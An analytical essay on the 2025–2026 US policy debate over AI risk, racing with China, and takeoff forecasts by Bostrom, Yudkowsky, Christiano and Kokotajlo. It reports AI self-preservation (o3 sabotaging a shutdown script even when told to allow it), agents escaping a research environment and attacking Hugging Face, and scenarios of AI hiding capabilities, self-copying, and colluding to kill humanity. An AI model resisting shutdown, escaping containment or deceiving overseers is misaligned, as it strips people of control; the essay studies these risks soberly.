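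Governments can already verify some things by satellite. Images can reveal large data centres such as Huawei's in Horinger, but they give only a rough idea of a site's computing power and cannot show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Evaluators inside companies could see much more, though neither government is likely to welcome the other's inspectors. Singer describes the science of verification as "nascent" and says it is not yet clear what is technically possible. This uncertainty is a good reason to do the research that the employees' letter asked for, and not to assume that a treaty signed today would hold.

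### The case against any agreement

Dodge, of the National Institute for Public Policy think tank, and Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several chip companies, think verification will never be good enough. Arms control works by limiting things that can be counted, such as missiles. But the same AI model can write a legal brief and help with a phishing campaign without any change that an inspector could see. They also expect the rule of law to put the United States at a disadvantage, because American courts would enforce the limits on American companies while the Chinese Communist Party ignored them.

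They support this with the history of treaties. Germany broke the Treaty of Versailles and faced no serious consequences, and the Soviet Union often violated its agreements. They add that President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, which spread nuclear knowledge for civilian use, sometimes helped countries build weapons. They propose instead that the United States deny China chips, chipmaking tools and expertise, and develop AI "as quickly as possible".

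The history is less one-sided than Dodge and Hochberg suggest. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. Russia later broke the treaty, which supports their view, but by then the treaty had kept a class of missiles out of Europe for many years. An agreement on AI might also be worth having even if it lasted only through the most dangerous period.

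Their plan also has enforcement problems. They say nobody can effectively inspect or cap computing power, but they want to control who gets the chips that provide it. These positions are compatible, because a government can police its own exports without inspecting a rival's data centres. But they report that chips reached forbidden buyers through Singapore and that at least eleven Chinese organisations tried to use restricted chips through cloud services. If that much leakage is tolerable in export controls, it is not obvious why a treaty would have to be perfect.

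Dodge and Hochberg's treatment of loss of control is weaker still. They describe an experiment by the research group Palisade in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers told it to allow the shutdown, it still got around the script in seven. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that AI systems are developing "a mind of their own", but they never explain how a country developing AI as fast as possible would keep such systems under control. They disclose that Anthropic's Claude wrote most of this part of their paper, which also contains the argument about verification. They make a serious case against relying on a Chinese promise, but it does not rule out domestic safety rules that use up only part of the US lead.

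### What Washington and Beijing have done

Before Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged them to discuss slowing down and to define which safety concerns were urgent. But on the morning of the talks, Trump wrote that "Super Intelligence" would be a big topic and that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is", according to The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi* (2026).

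The two governments nevertheless agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with a meeting due by November. They also agreed to set up a channel for serious AI incidents, which some people compared to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what would count as an incident or what each side would have to tell the other.

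Within hours of the White House announcement, Trump ruled out anything closer. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes him telling reporters, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot." He added that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". In the same period, KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* reports, he said that working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American companies. Trump has a point about sharing technology, since the leader has more to lose. But pacing does not require either country to hand over its AI models, and in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a large lead allows a country to be careful.

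Bessent has been more open to cooperation. In a speech on 10 November, he said the two countries would keep competing but had to work together to reduce risks and avoid misunderstandings. The dialogue would let them share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends something close to this. It wants the two governments to use the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI abilities and to prepare ways of verifying them. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that a week after Bessent's speech, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

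Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. Bessent said on his return that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than a 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is also much vaguer, because a person who approves hundreds of targets chosen by a machine is involved in each decision without really making it. The agreement does not cover the automation of AI research, which Amodei and the employees who signed the July letter most want to slow.

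## How have officials argued that the warnings were wrong?

Since early 2025, officials have argued with growing confidence that the danger of losing control of AI is tiny, which would make racing much easier to defend. Vice President Vance made an early, mild version of this argument at an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, the theme of an earlier summit, and that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". The Washington Times (2025) reports that he expected it to be won by building, from power plants to chip factories.

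Vance added that this did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window", according to The Daily Signal (2025). In the full speech, published by The Spectator, he also advised governments to ask who benefits when a large company requests safety rules. Someone could agree with all of these arguments about priorities and still expect a catastrophe. Six months later, Sacks went further and said that events had refuted the doomers.

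### The post of 9 August 2025

Sacks published his post two days after OpenAI released GPT-5. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reprints it in full. He wrote that the doomers had expected the leading AI model to improve itself, "leaving others in the dust, and quickly achieving a godlike superintelligence". Instead, he saw five American companies competing closely, with cheap open models not far behind, a situation he called "Goldilocks".

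The post contains six claims that someone could check.

| Sacks's claim | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Doomers predicted a rapid takeoff by one leading model | Read what they wrote before August 2025 |
| The leading models cluster around similar scores | Compare them on tests hard enough to separate them |
| Companies keep leapfrogging one another | Record which company has the best model over time |
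| Models are specialising, for example in coding or mathematics | See whether the best model at one task is ordinary at others |
| People must still prompt models and verify their work | Measure how long and how well models work unsupervised |
| Forecasts of drastic job losses are overhyped | Follow employment over the period each forecast covers |

The argument depends mostly on the first claim. If few doomers expected a single model to pull far ahead of the rest by 2025, the clustering that Sacks observed is not evidence against them.

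He described that summer's market fairly enough, although Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, found it unclear which five companies he meant. He was also right that companies could not keep leapfrogging one another if one of them had achieved a rapid takeoff. The leapfrogging is good evidence that none had by August 2025. But many people who worry about takeoff expect it to begin only when AI can do most AI research by itself, and they would expect close competition until then. The scores therefore don't show whether a takeoff will come later. They may also have clustered partly because the tests were easy.

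Sacks found the number of competitors reassuring. He quoted the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan, who expected "a balance of power between various human/AI fusions" rather than one dominant AGI. This assumes that each AI will keep serving the people it works for, which people who warn about loss of control doubt. If companies cannot control their systems, having five of them is no safer than having one. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, adding teams made a disaster more likely because each team had more reason to neglect safety. Close competition does reduce the separate danger that one company or government will use AI to dominate everyone else.

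The claim about supervision bears more directly on loss of control. Sacks wrote that models were "still at zero in terms of setting their own objective function", the measure of success that a system tries to maximise, and that people had to give them context, prompt them heavily, check the results and repeat the process. However, an AI system can escape control without choosing its own goals, by pursuing a goal that people gave it in ways they did not expect. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had first broken out of a controlled research environment, as Kahn (2026) recounts in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*. That incident does not show that the models had invented a purpose of their own, but it does show that whether models set their own objectives is too narrow a test of whether they can escape control.

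On jobs, Sacks had already told an Amazon Web Services conference in Washington that AI could more easily replace pieces of a job than a whole one. KTVZ reports that he was responding to Amodei, who had said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment as high as 20%. A few months was too short a time to test that forecast. Lichtenberg pointed to a survey by the employment consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which found that layoffs rose by 140% in July 2025 and linked nearly half of them to AI and "technological updates". That category is broad and the figures cover a single month, so they don't test the forecast well either. Unemployment and extinction are also separate questions, and a forecaster could be wrong about one and right about the other.

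Sacks was more cautious than the line people remember, "Doomer narratives were wrong". He put a question mark after his title, "A best case scenario for AI?", and wrote that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change". He also wrote that there was "no guarantee that this continues", though he meant that the market might shrink to a few companies, not that AI might become dangerous. With these qualifications, the post is a reasonable report on the state of competition in August 2025, but the claim that doomer narratives were wrong is a much larger conclusion.

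The economist Tyler Cowen, who co-runs Marginal Revolution, agreed with Sacks. He was pleased with GPT-5 but thought it was evidence against extreme predictions of both destruction and utopia, and he found the replies to Sacks's post "rather unconvincing". Axios was more doubtful that the competition would last. It noted that Google came to dominate internet search after the market had seemed settled, so companies' early positions in an industry may be a poor guide to who leads it later.

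### Anthropic and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In October 2025 Sacks turned from disputing the doomers' forecasts to questioning their motives. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had published an essay about his fears of AI, which he first gave as a speech at a safety conference in Berkeley. Sacks responded by alleging regulatory capture. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, also questioned some safety advocates' motives that week. It adds that safety groups saw both men's remarks as an attempt to intimidate critics.

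Zeff heard Clark's speech in person and thought it was a sincere account of a technologist's reservations about his own product. He also saw a problem with Sacks's accusation that Anthropic was subtly manipulating the government. Sacks then complained that the company kept setting itself against the Trump administration, but a company that wanted favours from federal regulators would normally try to stay on good terms with them. Some well-known investors sided with Anthropic, including the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, according to Fortune.

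In November 2025, the "Doomer Industrial Complex" extended the charge to donors. Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture, who had mapped hundreds of groups that want strict rules or a moratorium on advanced AI. She traced more than $1 billion to a small circle that included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and concluded that the movement was "a top down one". Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks cited a survey as evidence that "propaganda money" had worked. In that survey, 83% of people in China but only 39% in the United States thought AI did more good than harm.

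The survey is weak evidence that the donations changed public opinion, though the donations are real and it is fair to ask how they have shaped the debate. Two months later, Sacks himself observed that people across Western countries are less optimistic about AI, which suggests causes other than an American publicity campaign. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the existential risks that the donors emphasise. One would expect people to share the donors' concerns if the donations had caused public distrust.

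Open Philanthropy, the largest of the donors, responded that AI had enormous potential as well as unprecedented risks, and that it supported nonpartisan work on both. Adelstein objected to this type of argument in general, saying that the fact that some wealthy people consider a risk serious "isn't an argument against it".

The label also groups together people who disagree about the facts. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that language models are too unreliable to lead to AGI by themselves. He wants AI regulation anyway, and wrote in 2023 that he was less concerned about superintelligence than about mediocre AI that many people rely on. Slow progress towards AGI would confirm his view of the technology without weakening his case for regulation, so Sacks's post does not refute that case.

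At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Sacks argued both that the doomers are mistaken and that their mistake helps China. He called their outlook a "self-inflicted injury" and feared that a "fit of pessimism" would produce 1,200 different state laws and cause the US to lose the AI race, according to Bove (2026), in *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*.

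### From "panic" to "hoax"

Sacks made his most careful later statement in a Fox Business interview in June 2026. He called AI "the new climate change", an imminent catastrophe that supposedly required government intervention, and said there was "very little evidence to support it". But he also said that he was "open to evidence" and that the government should act if there was a real problem. He named one, describing Anthropic's Mythos model as "at the level of a cyber weapon". This leaves room to disagree about the evidence, and a doomer could in principle change his mind by showing him test results.

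The September warnings came from people closer to the technology. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that the industry understood the potential dangers and was going ahead anyway, according to PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026). Within days, Amodei published his call for a slowdown, and Altman and Musk agreed with it. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* that the three men's companies build most of the frontier models the United States is using in its race with China.

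Sacks told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic," and said that developers were responsible for making their technology safe. Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks also suggested someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. On the podcast *All-In*, he and his co-hosts speculated that the whole reaction was a "psyop" (psychological operation) connected with the coming elections and growing competition from open models.

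Trump was blunter. On 13 September he blamed unnamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen", but conceded in the same answer that "we can put guardrails", the Associated Press reported. The next day he posted a series of messages calling the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy" to sabotage America and his legacy. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He then phoned Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, and told the audience over the loudspeaker that "the robots will not be taking over". Basu (2026) notes in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump grouped the fear of AI with climate change, the Russia investigation and his own impeachments.

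He made the comparison again on 26 September. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* quotes him telling reporters, "You're all supposed to be dead now, because of global warming."

Other Republicans did not go as far. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that nobody needed to panic, but he wanted "some guardrails, some safety measures" so that AI "doesn't run away". He proposed that industry leaders and officials meet to agree on them, which suggests he did not think the danger was a hoax.

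### Which arguments bear on whether the warnings are true?

Officials have given at least six different reasons for dismissing the warnings. Only the first two are evidence about the danger itself.

| Argument | Example | Does it bear on whether the warnings are true? |
|---|---|---|
| A forecast failed | Sacks's post, August 2025 | Yes, if doomers made the forecast and its date has passed |
| Past scares came to nothing | Trump on global warming, September 2026 | Somewhat, as a reason to doubt alarms in general |
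| The people warning have a motive | Sacks on Anthropic and donors, since October 2025 | Only where others cannot check what they say |
| The real danger is state control | Sacks's post, August 2025 | No, because both dangers could exist |
| Pessimism will lose the race | Sacks at Davos, January 2026 | No, because a true warning can be costly to heed |
| Companies can slow down without permission | Sacks, September 2026 | No, although it tests whether they mean it |

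Trump's comparison with past scares has some merit. Many predicted disasters never arrived, which is a good reason to ask for evidence before spending heavily to prevent another. But his examples are poor. Climate scientists did not generally predict that everyone would be dead by 2026, and the warming they did predict has continued. The Russia investigation was about what had happened in an election, so it is not evidence of how reliable forecasts of catastrophe are. Trump's claim that the feared events "won't happen" is also a forecast, and he gave no reason for it beyond his distrust of those who disagree.

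Sacks takes the danger of state control seriously. In his August post he wrote that the most likely bad outcome was "a marriage of corporate and state power". He compared it to what the Twitter Files, internal documents that Musk gave to journalists, had revealed about social media moderation. Improve the News summarised his position in the headline *David Sacks Says AI Threat is 'Orwellian' Not Existential*. He has held this position even against Trump. In June 2026 he opposed government ownership of shares in AI companies and warned against nationalising them, while Trump hinted that he liked the idea, according to Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*.

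Sacks's fear is a reason to design safety rules carefully, since a government that can block a model could abuse that power. But it is not evidence that people will keep control of AI, and losing control of a system able to watch and censor a whole population would also be worrying. His fear is also hard to reconcile with Trump's view that the president is the only guardrail AI needs, because that would leave a great deal of power in one person's hands.

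Officials have a better debating point when they challenge AI companies to slow down without permission. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that in September Sacks asked why companies needed the government's approval to slow down when they could do so at once. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* observed that none of the chief executives who had endorsed a slowdown had named a model that would be delayed by it. Executives who say their product may be catastrophic but keep improving it at full speed invite doubts about their sincerity.

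The companies answer that one developer stopping alone would do little for safety, because its competitors would carry on, and that agreeing to stop together could break antitrust law. They have also done a little of what Sacks suggested. OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after the July break-in and kept some of its largest training runs on hold while it added new controls, according to Kahn. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that by the end of November Anthropic had postponed some releases and delayed the start of training its next model by six weeks. These delays set the companies back somewhat, but they are much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. Sacks is right that the companies could do more, but even if they did nothing, that would not make their systems any less dangerous.

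### Regulatory capture and everyone else's motives

A company's motives matter because outsiders cannot examine its unreleased models and often have to take its word for what those models can do. Olson (2026) writes in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that most people agree the AI industry needs oversight, but few trust either the industry or the safety advocates who come from inside it. If Anthropic gains from alarming people, that is a reason to have its claims tested independently, and its motives matter little once that is done.

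According to the theory of regulatory capture, a large company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule drives smaller competitors out of the market. Fixed costs can have this effect. Suppose every developer had to pay $5 million a year for safety audits. That would be less than 0.01% of Anthropic's revenue, which was running at about $65 billion a year in August 2026, but half the revenue of a start-up that takes in $10 million. Sacks used this argument in his reply to Amodei's November proposals. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," he wrote, but they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are adopting.

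Amodei had answered part of this in August. He said that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and favour smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt developers below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most capable models. In the example above, if companies with revenue under $500 million were exempt, no developer would pay more than 1% of its revenue. He accepted that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but blamed the cost of compute, which open models do not remove because someone still has to pay to run them.

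Exemptions answer the objection about start-ups better than the one about open models. A company that publishes a very capable model cannot supervise what people do with it afterwards, so rules that require supervision could make publication impossible. That August, Sacks called proposals for an industry body to set safety standards a "Trojan horse of a FINRA for AI", according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026). FINRA is the private organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Sacks expected voluntary standards to become compulsory and to disadvantage open models. Safety advocates have long replied that small and open models can be dangerous too, since users can remove their safeguards. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the exemptions harder to defend. If small developers' models are dangerous, exempting them leaves dangerous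 models outside the rules, and including them brings back the burdens that Sacks complains of.

Sacks had also warned of a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He said models would wait for approval while China accepted no such constraint. Kahn replied that regulation and competition often coexist. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, and the United States won the Cold War while strictly regulating nuclear material. China also has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. Neither Sacks's warning nor these examples show how long AI models would wait, which depends on how many models a law covers and how many testers the government hires.

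Trump's view of the companies' motives contradicts his adviser's. He asked why chief executives would want regulations that could cripple their own businesses. Sacks thinks they want them because the rules would help those businesses. Either could be right about a particular rule, but the same rule can hardly do both to the same company. Gavin Baker, an investor who appeared on *All-In* in August, complained that Amodei's warnings had turned the public against AI and were making business difficult for the whole industry, Anthropic presumably included. (He also said people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's communications chief called that "complete and utter nonsense".)

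The companies may have other reasons to warn of danger. Describing a product as frighteningly powerful can help sell it, and Anthropic has been preparing to sell shares. A developer facing lawsuits, as OpenAI is in Florida, might also welcome a federal standard it could cite in court.

People who dismiss the warnings have interests too. The New York Times investigated Sacks's interests in *Silicon Valley's man in the White House is benefiting himself and his friends* on 30 November 2025. According to The Nerd Reich's *Silicon Valley Sacks Washington* (2025), the newspaper called his job "one of the most advantageous moonlighting roles in the federal government" because he influenced technology policy while working as a technology investor. Some of the criticism came from Trump's own movement. His former strategist Steve Bannon told the Times that "the tech bros are out of control" (quoted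 by the blog emptywheel, 2025). Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) also accuses Sacks of steering policy to benefit the industry, though the watchdog's title shows that it had taken a side.

Sacks argued that the Times had an agenda, because its reporters had put accusations to him and then dropped those he refuted. Gizmodo wrote that this is how journalism works. Among Sacks's allies, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen praised him for volunteering for public service, and Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce called the Times article "almost strategic sabotage". Sacks's firm, Craft Ventures, had moved to sell its stakes in Meta and xAI when he began advising the White House. This removed some of the conflict of interest, but he still had a general interest in a thriving AI industry.

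Nvidia's interest is simpler because it sells the chips, and a slowdown in training or building data centres would probably reduce its sales. Huang has quarrelled publicly with Amodei about AI's effects, and he was holding the phone when Trump told the Los Angeles audience that robots would not take over.

If financial interest discredits Amodei's warnings, it discredits reassurance from Sacks and Huang at least as much. It is fairest to give more weight to people who speak against their own interests. Coxon gave up a job at one of the world's most valuable start-ups. Greg Brockman helped launch a fund that opposes strict AI laws, but he and Altman have since asked for limits on AI. Neither case proves that the danger is real, but each is hard to explain by money alone.

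### How the claims changed

Between August 2025 and December 2026, the officials' conclusion became more sweeping and their reasons harder to test. In his post, Sacks made predictions and observations that anyone could compare with later events, and he admitted that things might change. Trump used the word "hoax" in September 2026 without qualification. Sacks had said in June that he was open to evidence, but nothing in Trump's remarks suggests what evidence would persuade him.

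In November 2025 Sacks could attribute the alarm mainly to wealthy donors and Anthropic, but a year later he was arguing with much of the industry. On 30 November 2026 Amodei published his proposed law, Altman and Brockman published their plan for limits, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, said the same week that there was "no path forward without regulation". Washington had meanwhile grown less sympathetic to the companies. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that the companies' leaders were becoming a "monumental political liability".

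Officials have also stopped playing down the technology. In August 2025, Sacks wrote that fears of job loss were "as overhyped as AGI itself". By the following August, he was saying that frontier AI was "too powerful to centralize" and that Amodei thought it "too powerful to distribute". This dispute is about who should hold a very powerful technology. Sacks's answer is to spread it among many companies and users, which works only if all of them can control what they have.

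## Did the "doomers" predict a single runaway AI?

Sacks wrote that the doomers had expected one self-improving model to leave the rest behind, but he named none of them. Some of the best-known writers on AI risk did expect something like that. Others expected several companies to stay close together and thought the result could be just as bad. Few gave a date, and the most detailed forecast put the takeoff in 2027, two years after Sacks declared the prediction refuted.

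### One AI that leaves the rest behind

The idea Sacks described goes back at least to 2008, when Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson on their shared blog. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, thousands of readers followed the argument. Hanson expected AI to develop like the Industrial Revolution, with many people building on one another's inventions over decades. Yudkowsky thought one AI might improve itself so fast that everyone else's work would hardly matter.

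The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in detail in *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014). He divided takeoffs into fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years), and slow (decades or centuries), and thought a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one. His moderate category includes much of what people now call a fast takeoff and some of what they call a slow one.

His reasoning starts from a simple formula:

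rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving an AI system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, people supply nearly all the effort. The system reaches what Bostrom called the crossover when it begins to supply most of the effort itself. From then on, each improvement increases the effort available for the next. In one of his illustrations, capability doubles every 18 months before the crossover. The next doubling takes seven and a half months, and within 18 months of the crossover the system is about a thousand times as capable. This result depends on his assumption that a system gets easier to improve as it gets better, which may not hold.

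Bostrom thought the number of projects that would go through a takeoff together depended on how long it lasted. He considered it highly unlikely that two projects would be close enough to do so in a fast takeoff, and highly likely that several would be in a slow one. A moderate takeoff could go either way, and he showed how a modest lead might then be enough. Suppose a project needs nine months to get from human-level AI to the crossover and three more to reach superintelligence, and its nearest rival is six months behind. The leader reaches superintelligence after twelve months and the rival reaches the crossover after fifteen, so the leader has at least three months to disable the competition.

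Bostrom compared this to two cyclists who stay close while climbing a hill but move apart once the leader passes the top and starts downhill. He looked at six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union had competed, such as the atomic bomb and satellites, and found that the leader had been between one month and five years ahead. He therefore expected rivals to be fairly close before a takeoff, which roughly matches the cluster of similar models in August 2025.

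Hanson disagreed with the whole picture. In a 2014 review on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he asked how one small project could improve software faster than the rest of the world put together. He argued that intelligence is a collection of many separate skills, so there is no single place to improve it. He imagined someone in the year 1000 who hears that "industry" is coming and pictures a blacksmith forging "an industry" and using it to rule a city. Industry actually required thousands of inventions in thousands of places. The competitive market that Sacks described looks a lot like what Hanson expected. But Hanson also thought software might need centuries to rival human abilities, which now looks far too slow.

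The closest match to Sacks's description comes from a written debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). Yudkowsky told Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, that he mainly expected economic growth to stay at 5% a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". His main evidence was evolution. Chimpanzees share most of the design of the human brain but have far less than a tenth of our effect on the world, so he argued that a small change in design can produce a huge change in ability. He sketched a scenario in which developers set an AI to work on its own design, and it hides what it can do, copies itself elsewhere on the internet and becomes superintelligent on stolen processors. He added that this was not the only way it could happen.

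Even so, the state of the market in August 2025 is little evidence against Yudkowsky's view, because he expected the world to look fairly normal until the jump. This is also a weakness of his view, since outsiders can check little of it before it is too late.

### Catastrophe among close competitors

Christiano expected AI to become powerful in steps, because before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, "we will probably have a slightly worse AI". He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% now, so even his slow takeoff would be extraordinarily fast by historical standards.

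He also saw less reason to expect one winner. In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, he agreed that very rapid change could give one project a decisive strategic advantage, but wrote that he otherwise did not see "much reason to think of AI as exceptional". His essay "What Failure Looks Like" (2019) describes a catastrophe without any runaway model. People hand more and more decisions to many AI systems that pursue slightly wrong goals, until they can no longer take back control.

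The steady, competitive progress that Sacks described fits Christiano's account better than Yudkowsky's. But Christiano and Yudkowsky both fear a catastrophe, and evidence that favors one account of how it would happen does not show that the fear is mistaken.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, argued that one project might win even if Christiano was right. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) assumed that progress would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times as fast. He still gave a chance of at least 30% that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage. He reasoned that at several points in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have beaten the entire world of thirty years earlier. At the faster pace, a lead of between about four months and three years would be equivalent to those thirty years.

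Kokotajlo also answered Hanson's question. He argued that the leader doesn't have to invent more than everyone else combined, because every project can use what the others publish. The project with the most secret discoveries is therefore ahead, and its lead grows if it makes them slightly faster than the runner-up. He imagined that the leading companies would "go quiet" early on, until a six-month lead was worth 15 to 150 years. At the speeds he had assumed, six months would be worth only 5 to 50 years, so his argument works only towards the top of that range.

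Kokotajlo's later scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), describes close competition in much more detail. It was published four months before Sacks's post. It assumes that the leading American company, called OpenBrain, is three to nine months ahead of its American rivals. In early 2026 several public models, one of them open-weight, match or beat OpenBrain's earlier public model. OpenBrain pulls ahead again late that year, "just as others seemed to be catching up". China steals one of its models in February 2027 and is two months behind by September.

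OpenBrain does gain a large advantage once AI takes over its research. By August 2027 its systems speed up progress in algorithms 25-fold, compared with 10-fold in China. But close competition adds to the danger in the story. When researchers find signs that OpenBrain's newest system is working against them, the company hesitates to stop using it because China is only two months behind. In one ending, the American and Chinese systems strike a bargain, and their joint successor kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and people stay in control.

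The team did not mean the story literally. Lifland, one of its members, said in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, the month after Sacks's post, so he cannot have had the book in mind. They illustrate the danger with a story about a single AI, but they give no date, and they think it makes no difference which company builds such an AI first or how many others are close behind.

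| Work | Speed of takeoff | Leading projects | Date | Outcome | Does Sacks's description fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014 | Probably minutes to years | One if fast, one or several if moderate | "Somewhat likely" this century | Depends on the AI's goals, which are hard to control | Partly |
| Yudkowsky, 2021 | Sudden | Probably one AI | None | Everyone dies | Yes, apart from timing |
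| Christiano, 2014 to 2021 | Years of accelerating growth | Several | None | Gradual loss of control is possible | No |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025 | About nine months from superhuman coder to superintelligence | Several companies, with China close behind | 2027 most likely, medians later | Extinction or continued human control | Partly |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Not essential to the argument | Any number | None | Everyone dies | Partly |

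### Does clustering count against a takeoff?

In August 2025, as Sacks himself wrote, people still had to prompt the models heavily and check their output, so the models had not yet reached Bostrom's crossover. The clustering is therefore evidence only against the view that a model would run away before AI could do much research.

Close competition before a takeoff is weak evidence of what happens afterwards, as a simple example shows. Suppose two laboratories work equally well, but one is three months ahead. Suppose also that capability, on some scale, doubles with every six months' worth of research at the old pace. The leader then builds an AI that makes its research ten times as fast, and the follower builds the same AI three months later.

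| Months after the leader speeds up | Leader's progress | Follower's progress | Gap in progress | Leader's capability relative to the follower's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 3 | 1.4 times |
| 1 | 10 | −2 | 12 | 4 times |
| 2 | 20 | −1 | 21 | 11 times |
| 3 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 32 times |
| 6 | 60 | 30 | 30 | 32 times |

The follower is always where the leader was three months earlier. At the start, an idea worth four months of work would let it overtake the leader. Three months later, it would need an idea worth more than two and a half years of work at the old pace.

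Several things could make the gap smaller. *AI 2027* assumes that about half of AI progress comes from better algorithms and the other half from more compute, which AI researchers cannot quickly increase. A tenfold speed-up in algorithms therefore makes overall progress only about five times as fast. In the example, the leader would then be about six times as capable as the follower, not 32 times. If the follower could also copy enough from the leader to cut its delay to one month, the ratio would fall to 1.8, and the two would still look fairly close.

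Bostrom recognised that imitation makes it harder for a leader to stay ahead, but he thought a follower could fall too far behind to understand what it was trying to copy. If progress levelled off, as Arbel and Tokson expect, the follower would catch up three months after the leader reached the limit.

A better version of Sacks's argument is that a runaway leader becomes less likely if AI does more and more of the research and no company pulls away. AI will probably take over research gradually, so the leader should start to pull away while AI is doing only part of the work. August 2025 was too early for this to be much of a test, but by late 2026 AI was doing a growing share of the work.

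### How close are the American companies now?

No American company had clearly left the others behind by December 2026, at least in public. Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first in late October and placed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second on its general index in November. By 8 December Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was ahead. Companies were therefore still leapfrogging one another, as Sacks had observed in his post 16 months earlier.

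The models' ranking also depends on the test and how it is run. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, Fable 5.2 scored 79% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70% with the standard setup. With a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, Astra scored 100%, according to figures the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected in November.

Companies also have models that the public cannot compare, which was already a problem when Sacks wrote his post, two days after GPT-5 came out. *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress*, a reply to Krishnan's claim that events had disproved imminent AGI, quotes the commentator Prinz. Prinz points out that OpenAI had given the name GPT-5 to a cheap, fast model while it had a different reasoning model that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

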